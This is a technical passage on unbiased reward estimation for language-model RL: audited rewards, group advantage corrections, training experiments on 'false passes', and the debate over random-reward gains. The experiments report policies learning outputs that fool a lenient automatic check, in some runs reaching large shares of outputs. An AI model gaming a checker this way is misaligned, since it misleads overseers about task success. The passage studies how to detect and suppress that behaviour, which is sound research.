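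An average of a symmetric function over all pairs of observations, or over all triples or larger sets, is called a U-statistic. Hoeffding introduced the idea in 1948. Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization*, show that the centred group gradient is one. With the leave-one-out baseline, output i contributes (rᵢ − r̄₋ᵢ)sᵢ, which is the average of (rᵢ − rⱼ)sᵢ over the other outputs j. Each pair therefore appears twice, once with sᵢ and once with −sⱼ, and the whole gradient is the average over pairs of

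½(rᵢ − rⱼ)(sᵢ − sⱼ).

The mean of this product is E[rs] − E[r]E[s], which equals the policy gradient E[rs] because the average score is zero. The pairwise form needs at least two outputs, but reward times score gives an unbiased estimate from a single output.

Zhou and colleagues also calculate how much error is added by estimating the baseline from the group. For bounded rewards, the leading term of the mean squared error is the same as it would be with the policy's exact average reward as the baseline, and the extra error is of order 1/K². In the two-choice example with scaled audited rewards and p = 0.05, estimating the baseline adds about 14% to the variance in a group of eight.

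### A random number of samples

The polynomial theorem assumes a maximum number of observations. Without a maximum, more functions have unbiased estimators. For example, if a trainer samples until the first success, the number of samples N has mean 1/q, so N is an unbiased estimate of 1/q.

van Opheusden, Acerbi and Ma (2020), in *Unbiased and Efficient Log-Likelihood Estimation with Inverse Binomial Sampling*, use the same stopping rule to estimate log q. They fit models of human behaviour that can simulate a response but can't calculate its probability. For each observed response, the method simulates until a simulated response matches. The estimate is

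−(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(N − 1)).

The term 1/k appears if the first k simulations all fail, which has probability (1 − q)ᵏ. The mean is therefore −Σ (1 − q)ᵏ/k, the series for log q. The variance stays bounded however small q is, but the expected number of simulations is 1/q. In three problems from cognitive science, this method generally estimated the models' parameters more accurately than running a fixed number of simulations, when both methods used the same number on average.

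The rule also gives an unbiased version of rejection sampling. The average score of a successful output is ∇t/t, the gradient of log t, so a trainer can estimate this gradient by sampling until the first success and using that output's score. At a success rate of 1%, this takes 100 audited outputs on average.

Estimating a non-polynomial function of a probability without bias requires a stopping rule with no upper limit on the number of samples. *Sequential estimation in the group testing problem* (2016) proves that under any sampling plan with a maximum length, even one whose actual length is random, an estimator's mean is a polynomial in that probability. The application is testing pooled samples from k people, where the infection rate depends on the k-th root of the probability that a pool is negative. *On the construction of unbiased estimators for the group testing problem* (2018) derives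 an unbiased estimator of this root for a plan that tests pools until a set number are negative.

Rhee and Glynn (2012) give a more general method in *A new approach to unbiased estimation for SDE's*, and they developed it further in 2015. Suppose S₀, S₁, S₂, … are increasingly accurate estimates whose means approach the target. The target then equals the mean of S₀ plus the means of all the later changes Sₙ − Sₙ₋₁. The method picks one change at random, with known probability pₙ, and divides it by pₙ. An audited reward is divided by its audit probability in the same way, but here the list of corrections is infinite.

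Blanchet and Glynn (2015) adapted the method to a function f of an average. The n-th correction applies f to the average of 2ⁿ samples, then subtracts the mean of the two values f takes at the averages of the two halves. For a smooth f, the correction typically shrinks like 2⁻ⁿ. If pₙ is proportional to 2^(−1.5n), both the variance and the expected number of samples are finite, as *When are Unbiased Monte Carlo Estimators More Preferable than Biased Ones?* (2024) explains for the general case. A draw uses only about 4.4 samples on average, but one draw in 512 needs at least 128, and the correction from exactly 128 samples is multiplied by about 790.

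This method fails for a capped average when the true average is exactly at the cap. The correction then shrinks only like 2^(−n/2), and no choice of pₙ keeps both the variance and the expected number of samples finite.

These estimates can also be negative when the target is positive. A negative estimate of a prompt's weight reverses that prompt's update for the batch. Jacob and Thiery (2013), in *On nonnegative unbiased estimators*, prove that no general method avoids negative values if the inputs can be any real numbers and f isn't constant. If a method always gave non-negative estimates, it would fail in the following case. The inputs start with a mean at which f is large, and a tiny fraction of them are replaced with values extreme enough to move the mean to a point where f is smaller. The method will rarely draw a replaced input, so its output will almost always be the same as before.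 Its average output can then fall to the new value of f only if some of the rare remaining outputs are negative.

This result does not always apply to inputs with a known finite range. For yes-or-no observations, Jacob and Thiery's condition allows a non-negative unbiased estimator even of min(q, c), but they warn that such methods may have an infinite expected running time.

### Transform first, then weight

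Audits usually make such methods unnecessary, because an audit reveals the reward r itself. The trainer can apply f to the known reward and then divide by the audit probability:

E[Z f(r)/p] = f(r).

This works for any f, including caps, roots and logarithms. With a reward c that is easy to compute, the formula is f(c) + Z(f(r) − f(c))/p. The earlier biases arose because the code divided by p before applying f, so it applied f to 20 instead of 1.

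In the two-choice example with p = 0.05, applying log(1 + x) after the weighting gave an expected update of −0.005 to B's logit. Applying it before the weighting gives 0.021, the same as a full audit. A cap of 5 applied before the weighting never changes a reward between 0 and 1. The new order doesn't correct a poor choice of f, however. With a square root, the expected update is −0.012, which is in the wrong direction because the full-audit update is also in the wrong direction.

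Weighting last also brings back the noise, so if the trainer added the cap to limit rewards of 20, moving it before the weighting defeats the cap's purpose.

For a function of several rewards, the expert has to audit all the outputs involved. The average of ½(rᵢ − rⱼ)² over all pairs in a group is an unbiased estimate of the variance of its rewards. If the audits are independent, the trainer can estimate this average by dividing the term by p² for each pair in which the expert audited both outputs, and counting every other pair as zero. The result can't be negative, unlike the variance estimate of El Mansouri and colleagues, which was −9.3 for two audited successes in a group of eight. But at p = 0.05 it is zero in at least 94% of groups of eight, because they contain fewer than two audits.

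A function of all eight rewards would need all eight audits. If each reward is audited independently with probability p = 0.05, all eight are audited in about one group in 26 billion.

### Correcting a whole group's advantages

Standardized advantages depend on every reward in the group, so auditing whole groups makes the correction practical. Sakib, Ahmed and Rahman proposed such a correction in a blog post of October 2026, *Audit the group, not the patch*, and Li and colleagues prove that it is unbiased. The trainer first calculates each output's standardized advantage from the cheap rewards, Aᵢ(cheap). With probability p, the expert then audits every output in the group that the cheap check accepted, and the trainer calculates the full-audit advantages, Aᵢ(full). The corrected advantage is

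Âᵢ = Aᵢ(cheap) + (Z/p)(Aᵢ(full) − Aᵢ(cheap)),

where Z is 1 if the expert audits the group. Since Z/p has mean 1, the mean of Âᵢ is Aᵢ(full). The division by the standard deviation happens inside each A, before the lottery enters the formula, so the correction is linear in Z. The probability p may differ between groups if the trainer fixes it before the lottery.

In the earlier group of four false passes and four failures, a false pass has an advantage of 0.94 under the cheap rewards and −0.94 under a full audit. With p = 0.28, the corrected advantage is 0.94 if the expert skips the group and

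0.94 − 1.87/0.28 ≈ −5.75

if not. The average is −0.94, as it should be. Auditing each accepted output separately with probability 0.28 would use the same expected number of audits, 1.12, but would reveal all four true rewards in only 0.6% of groups.

The corrected advantages must not be standardized again. The −5.75 is far larger in magnitude than 2.47, the limit for a standardized advantage in a group of eight. Standardizing would shrink it back to −0.94 but leave the 0.94 of an unaudited group unchanged, so the average would be 0.72 × 0.94 − 0.28 × 0.94 ≈ +0.41. Li and colleagues therefore turn off the trainer's standardization. Subtracting the group mean changes nothing because the corrected advantages already sum to zero.

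The variance of the corrected advantage is (1 − p)/p times the squared change, (Aᵢ(full) − Aᵢ(cheap))². For the false pass, the corrected advantage has a mean of −0.94 and a standard deviation of 3.0. In one of Li and colleagues' two environments, training with this correction led to lower accuracy than training with a biased but less noisy audit design. The correction also keeps any bias of the full-audit update relative to the policy gradient, such as the reversals that Gupta found.

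### A denominator from other data

The trainer can also keep the division but compute the denominator, D, from earlier batches, like the running statistics in Pop-Art. The current audit lottery doesn't affect D, so the expected update is the centred full-audit update divided by D.

For example, in the group of one false pass and one failure with p = 0.28, the false pass had an average standardized advantage of +0.31, though a full audit would give −0.71. Its average difference from the group mean was −0.50, so dividing by any fixed positive D gives a negative average advantage. If D is instead the standard deviation of an earlier, independent group of the same kind, 1/D averages 1.08, so the average advantage is −0.54.

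Using the same denominator D for all prompts only changes the learning rate. If each prompt has its own D, the expected update for each prompt keeps the right direction, but the prompts' relative weights depend on the average of 1/D. By the polynomial theorem, no denominator based on a fixed number of audited 0/1 rewards can make that average exactly 1/√(t(1 − t)). Sparse audits also often leave a prompt with no audited success, which makes its D zero. Pooling rewards over many earlier batches makes a zero D much less likely. The pooled value lags behind the policy, but if all prompts share it, the lag affects only the size of the update.

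The advantages aren't bounded when the denominator comes from other data. In the example, a caught false pass gets an advantage of −4.3 if the earlier group's false pass escaped its audit, compared with −0.71 under ordinary standardization.

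## What training runs show

Li and colleagues tested several of these audit schemes by training language models with them. In their arithmetic-puzzle environment, they trained the 3-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-3B for 40 steps, with 32 prompts per step and eight outputs per prompt. At the start, about a quarter of the policy's outputs were false passes. A stricter automatic check replaced the expert and audited 28% of the outputs that the more lenient check accepted. It also labelled all the other outputs, but only to measure the results.

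### Scaled corrections with and without standardization

Two runs used the correction form with the same random seed, one with centred advantages and the other with standardized ones. In the last ten steps, false passes made up 0.82% of outputs in the centred run and 19.06% in the standardized run. This agrees with the earlier calculation for a group of four false passes and four failures, in which standardization left almost no expected pressure against false passes.

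Each figure comes from a single run. Li and colleagues made the same comparison with a biased audit rule that doesn't scale its corrections, and false passes fell to 0.08% with standardization and 0.00% without it. The problem seems to come from combining standardization with large scaled corrections, since standardization alone doesn't preserve false passes.

The centred run had fewer correct answers late in training, though, at 38.7% compared with 42.5% in the standardized run. Most of the false passes it removed became failures. Failures made up about 60% of its outputs, compared with 38% in the standardized run.

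An unbiased correction can still leave false passes if their target reward is no lower than that of an ordinary failure. When the target for a false pass was 0.2, the same as for an ordinary failure, instead of −0.8, the centred run ended with 14.7% false passes. In the programming environment, auditing every accepted output left 21.1%, 1.4% and 8.4% false passes across three runs when a caught false pass got the same reward as a failure. With the harsher penalty of −2.5, full audits eliminated false passes in all three runs.

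Li and colleagues also tested the prediction that, with standardized advantages, whether individual or whole-group audits work better depends on the penalty for caught false passes. With a penalty of −11.5, individual audits reduced late false passes by 39 and 32 percentage points more than whole-group audits in two pairs of runs, as predicted. With a reward of 0 instead, whole-group audits were predicted to do slightly better. They did, by an average of 1.2 points over three pairs, but this difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.21).

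The expected update at the start of training usually predicted the outcome. For each of 39 runs, Li and colleagues calculated the total advantage on false passes, using the starting policy and about 1,000 prompts. They used the sign of this total to predict whether training would suppress false passes, and were right for 33 runs, including 13 of the 16 whose predictions they had recorded beforehand. They didn't compare this with a simpler predictor. The size of the total was less informative. One adaptive audit rule made it more negative than a simpler rule did, but ended with 47.8% false passes, compared with 31.3% for the simpler rule.

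### A biased rule that gave better accuracy

The biased audit rule checks whole groups, starting with those that have the fewest accepted outputs, and stops when it reaches the audit budget. Each false pass it catches gets −0.8. The expected update differs from the full-audit update because groups with many accepted outputs usually go unaudited, and the −0.8 isn't scaled to make up for this.

The order concentrates audits where false passes get the largest advantages. With standardized advantages and groups of eight, a false pass has an advantage of 2.47 if it is the only accepted output and 0.54 if it is one of six. The rule also adds little noise, because chance affects only the order of tied groups and whether the last group fits in the budget.

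Li and colleagues compared this rule with two unbiased corrections at about the same audit budget. The first applies to individual outputs and uses centred advantages. The second is the group-level correction from the previous section, which scales the change in standardized advantages. They also ran full audits. The table shows how many percentage points higher the biased rule's accuracy was on 1,000 test problems.

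| Comparison | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased rule minus per-output correction | 6.1 | 11.8 | 7.3 |
| Biased rule minus group-level correction | 8.0 | 11.5 | 10.0 |
| Biased rule minus full audit | −2.1 | 0.0 | 2.2 |

Both unbiased corrections reduced false passes, to below 1% with the per-output correction and to between 0.35% and 2.19% with the group-level one, but they also gave fewer correct answers. For the per-output correction, a test across the three seeds gave p = 0.040 for the difference in test accuracy and p = 0.055 for the difference in correct answers late in training. With only three seeds, these p-values are fairly weak evidence, although the difference had the same sign each time.

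Standardization doesn't explain the gap between the biased rule and the per-output correction. The biased rule used standardized advantages in this comparison, but its lead grew to 14.0 and 9.4 points when Li and colleagues switched it to centred advantages for two of the seeds.

Unfinished answers don't explain much of the gap either. In one run with the group-level correction, 23.4% of test outputs had no readable answer, nearly always because they reached the length limit. Doubling the limit made only 7 of the 1,863 cut-off outputs correct. With the other two seeds, few outputs lacked a readable answer, and the biased rule still led by at least 10 points.

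The group-level correction has the same expected update as a full audit on any given batch, yet its accuracy was much lower than in the full-audit runs. Li and colleagues therefore attribute the gap to noise in the estimate and the allocation of audits, not to the target. This argument applies less directly to the per-output correction, which targets the centred full-audit update.

In a further run, they kept the group-level correction but audited groups with few accepted outputs more often, dividing by the new probabilities to keep the correction unbiased. Test accuracy rose by 6.8 points, to within 1.2 points of the biased rule's accuracy. But they ran this with only one seed, and they chose the probabilities using 5,250 labels that they didn't count in the training budget of about 1,500 labels.

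Li and colleagues haven't identified which part of the noise causes the damage. The noise may turn back into bias because the code clips the gradient and uses an adaptive optimizer, both of which are nonlinear.

### How far the audit results extend

The biased rule works only if it audits enough of the right groups. When Li and colleagues kept the same penalty and budget rule but audited whole groups in random order, false passes made up 50% of late outputs in the arithmetic puzzles. In the programming environment, they made up 36% to 52%, compared with less than 0.2% under the original order.

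The biased rule can also fail when fewer outputs are audited. With 10% of accepted outputs audited in the programming environment, it left 40% and 45% false passes in two runs. The group-level correction reduced them to 0.8% at the same audit rate, though in a single run. Scaling compensates for a low audit rate in the expected update, whereas the biased rule discourages false passes less as the audit rate falls.

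The accuracy loss from unbiased corrections appeared only in the arithmetic puzzles. In the programming environment, test accuracy with the group-level correction was within about one point of test accuracy with the biased rule in all three seeds. But accuracy there barely changed even when false passes were widespread, so this comparison could easily have missed a real difference.

Li and colleagues also adapted Moya and colleagues' method, which keeps the proxy reward and adds an inverse-weighted correction. False passes rose to 65% late in training, or 15% if the correction kept the component along the proxy-reward gradient. The original method had made the policy collapse within one step, and its guarantees don't cover the adapted version, so these results are weak evidence of how the method performs in its intended setting.

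All these experiments used models of 3 or 4 billion parameters and training windows of 40 steps that began after false passes had become common. The strict check was fast, and Li and colleagues assumed it was reliable. They didn't test expensive or fallible audits, or whether false passes return in longer training.

### Training on random rewards

Researchers can also look for bias by removing all useful information from the reward. Suppose a coin toss determines each output's reward R. Since R is independent of the output, and the average score is zero,

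E[R s] = E[R] E[s] = 0.

An unbiased update is therefore zero on average. If the policy's parameters still move consistently in one direction across many runs, the training code must be adding a bias.

Standardization doesn't cause a bias in the random-reward test. The rewards in a group are independent tosses of the same coin, so every output has the same expected standardized advantage, which is zero because the advantages in a group sum to zero. Audits don't have this symmetry, because the noise in a scaled audited reward depends on the true reward. Training code can therefore pass the random-reward test and still give the wrong expected update with sparse audits.

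Clipping the probability ratio is a more plausible source of bias in this test if the code makes more than one update per batch.

A change in average accuracy is weaker evidence of bias than a change in the average parameters. Accuracy is a nonlinear function of the parameters, so noise alone can raise or lower its average. Suppose a policy gives the correct answer with probability 0.9, and a random update raises or lowers the correct answer's log-odds by 1 with equal probability. The average update is zero, but the probability becomes either 0.961 or 0.768, so its average falls to 0.864. If the probability starts at 0.1, the same update raises its average to 0.136.

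### The dispute over random rewards

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) reported that random or incorrect rewards could greatly improve the mathematics model Qwen2.5-Math-7B. According to the review *Checking the Checkers* (2026), random rewards raised its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse.

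Shao and colleagues attribute the gains to a bias in GRPO that amplifies behaviour the model already tends to produce. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math models often solve problems by writing Python-like code without running it, and their answers are more often correct when they write such code. Training with random rewards made them write it more often.

They suggest that ratio clipping causes the amplification. With limits of 20%, a token's probability can rise from 0.5 to 0.6 before the upper limit removes its gradient, while a token at 0.01 can rise only to 0.012. But the lower limit allows equal decreases, to 0.4 and 0.008, so the limits alone don't prove that likely tokens gain on average.

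The 2025 blog post *Heuristics Considered Harmful*, by Oertell, Zhan and colleagues, compared four training methods on the same model. Two of them, RLOO and REBEL, are designed to follow the policy gradient. RLOO uses the leave-one-out baseline, and REBEL fits changes in log-probability to differences in reward. With random rewards, accuracy stayed flat under RLOO and REBEL but changed considerably under PPO and GRPO. GRPO improved the model with one random seed and made it worse with another.

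The opposite results for two seeds show that GRPO is sensitive to noise, but they don't establish a bias, which should push in the same direction on average. Part of the difference between methods could also come from step size, because the standard deviation of fair coin tosses is about 0.5 and dividing by it roughly doubles the advantages. A fair comparison would match the step sizes and average over many seeds.

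Oertell and colleagues found more direct evidence of bias in a problem with two equally good choices. GRPO favoured whichever choice was more likely at the start, while ordinary policy-gradient training did not. This suggests that GRPO can be systematically biased, but not that the same bias explains the gains in mathematics.

In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) tested the clipping explanation by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on random rewards with and without ratio clipping. Accuracy often improved in the runs without clipping, and some of the clipped runs lost accuracy. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens in the runs that used it. The gains therefore don't require clipping, although it may still influence their size or frequency.

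They also calculated that the unclipped part of the objective is at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. This is weaker evidence, because the ratio compares average sizes and ignores sign. With random rewards, the unclipped part is mostly noise. By the earlier formula for bias over many steps, a bias one seventeenth the size of the noise would add up to as much as the accumulated noise after about 17² ≈ 290 independent terms.

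Chen and colleagues propose that strong models benefit more from random rewards because they produce fewer wrong outputs that could be rewarded by chance. If n of K outputs are correct, true rewards give the correct outputs a total centred advantage of n(K − n)/K. Random rewards reduce this total by the same amount on average, so the expected advantage is zero for strong and weak models alike. The calculation can explain why strong models fluctuate less, but not why they improve on average.

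The experiments also used different prompts and training settings. Chen and colleagues note that Oertell and colleagues used a fifth of the learning rate in *Spurious Rewards*, half its batch size and different training problems, and cut off outputs at 1,024 tokens. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that training should at least beat the original model's accuracy when its prompt includes a few worked examples, since adding examples requires no training.

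Another explanation is that the model had already seen the test problems. *Checking the Checkers* cites a finding from *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. *Reasoning or Memorization?* also found stable gains on a new set of problems only with correct rewards. Chen and colleagues respond that a Llama model also improved under random rewards, but they note that the models it was derived from show signs of having seen MATH-500.

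To avoid testing on memorized problems, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) used newly generated arithmetic problems in *Probe with Participation Trophies*. They trained versions of OLMo-2 saved at different points in its original training. Across twelve versions from the later stage of that training, the average change in accuracy under random rewards ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points and exceeded +10 points for only three. Memorized test problems therefore can't explain all such gains.

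The largest average gain came from a version that started at 13.5% accuracy. Four of its eight runs reached 59% to 78%. A run starting at 13.5% can lose at most 13.5 points but can gain up to 86.5, so a few lucky runs can raise the average a lot even if the update is unbiased. These results don't show whether that happened here. Mao and colleagues also often report only their best run. Identifying it requires the correct answers, so its accuracy doesn't measure what random rewards achieve on average.

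In another experiment, Mao and colleagues trained two versions of OLMo-2 on identical outputs with identical random rewards, 16 times for each set of outputs. When the outputs came from the earlier version, the earlier version gained 0.6 points on average and the later one gained 4.5. When they came from the later version, the average gains were 2.9 and 13.7 points, respectively. The two versions responded differently to the same data, so the quality of the outputs can't be the whole explanation.

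The prompt also mattered. Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, and one model's accuracy rose from 20.5% to 68.5% in its best run. Without the instruction, accuracy stayed between 14.5% and 23% in all 32 runs. Random rewards can apparently strengthen abilities that the prompt brings out, but this experiment doesn't show whether they do so through bias or noise. *Checking the Checkers* describes the cause of the gains as an open question, partly because the studies differ in their prompts, models and clipping.
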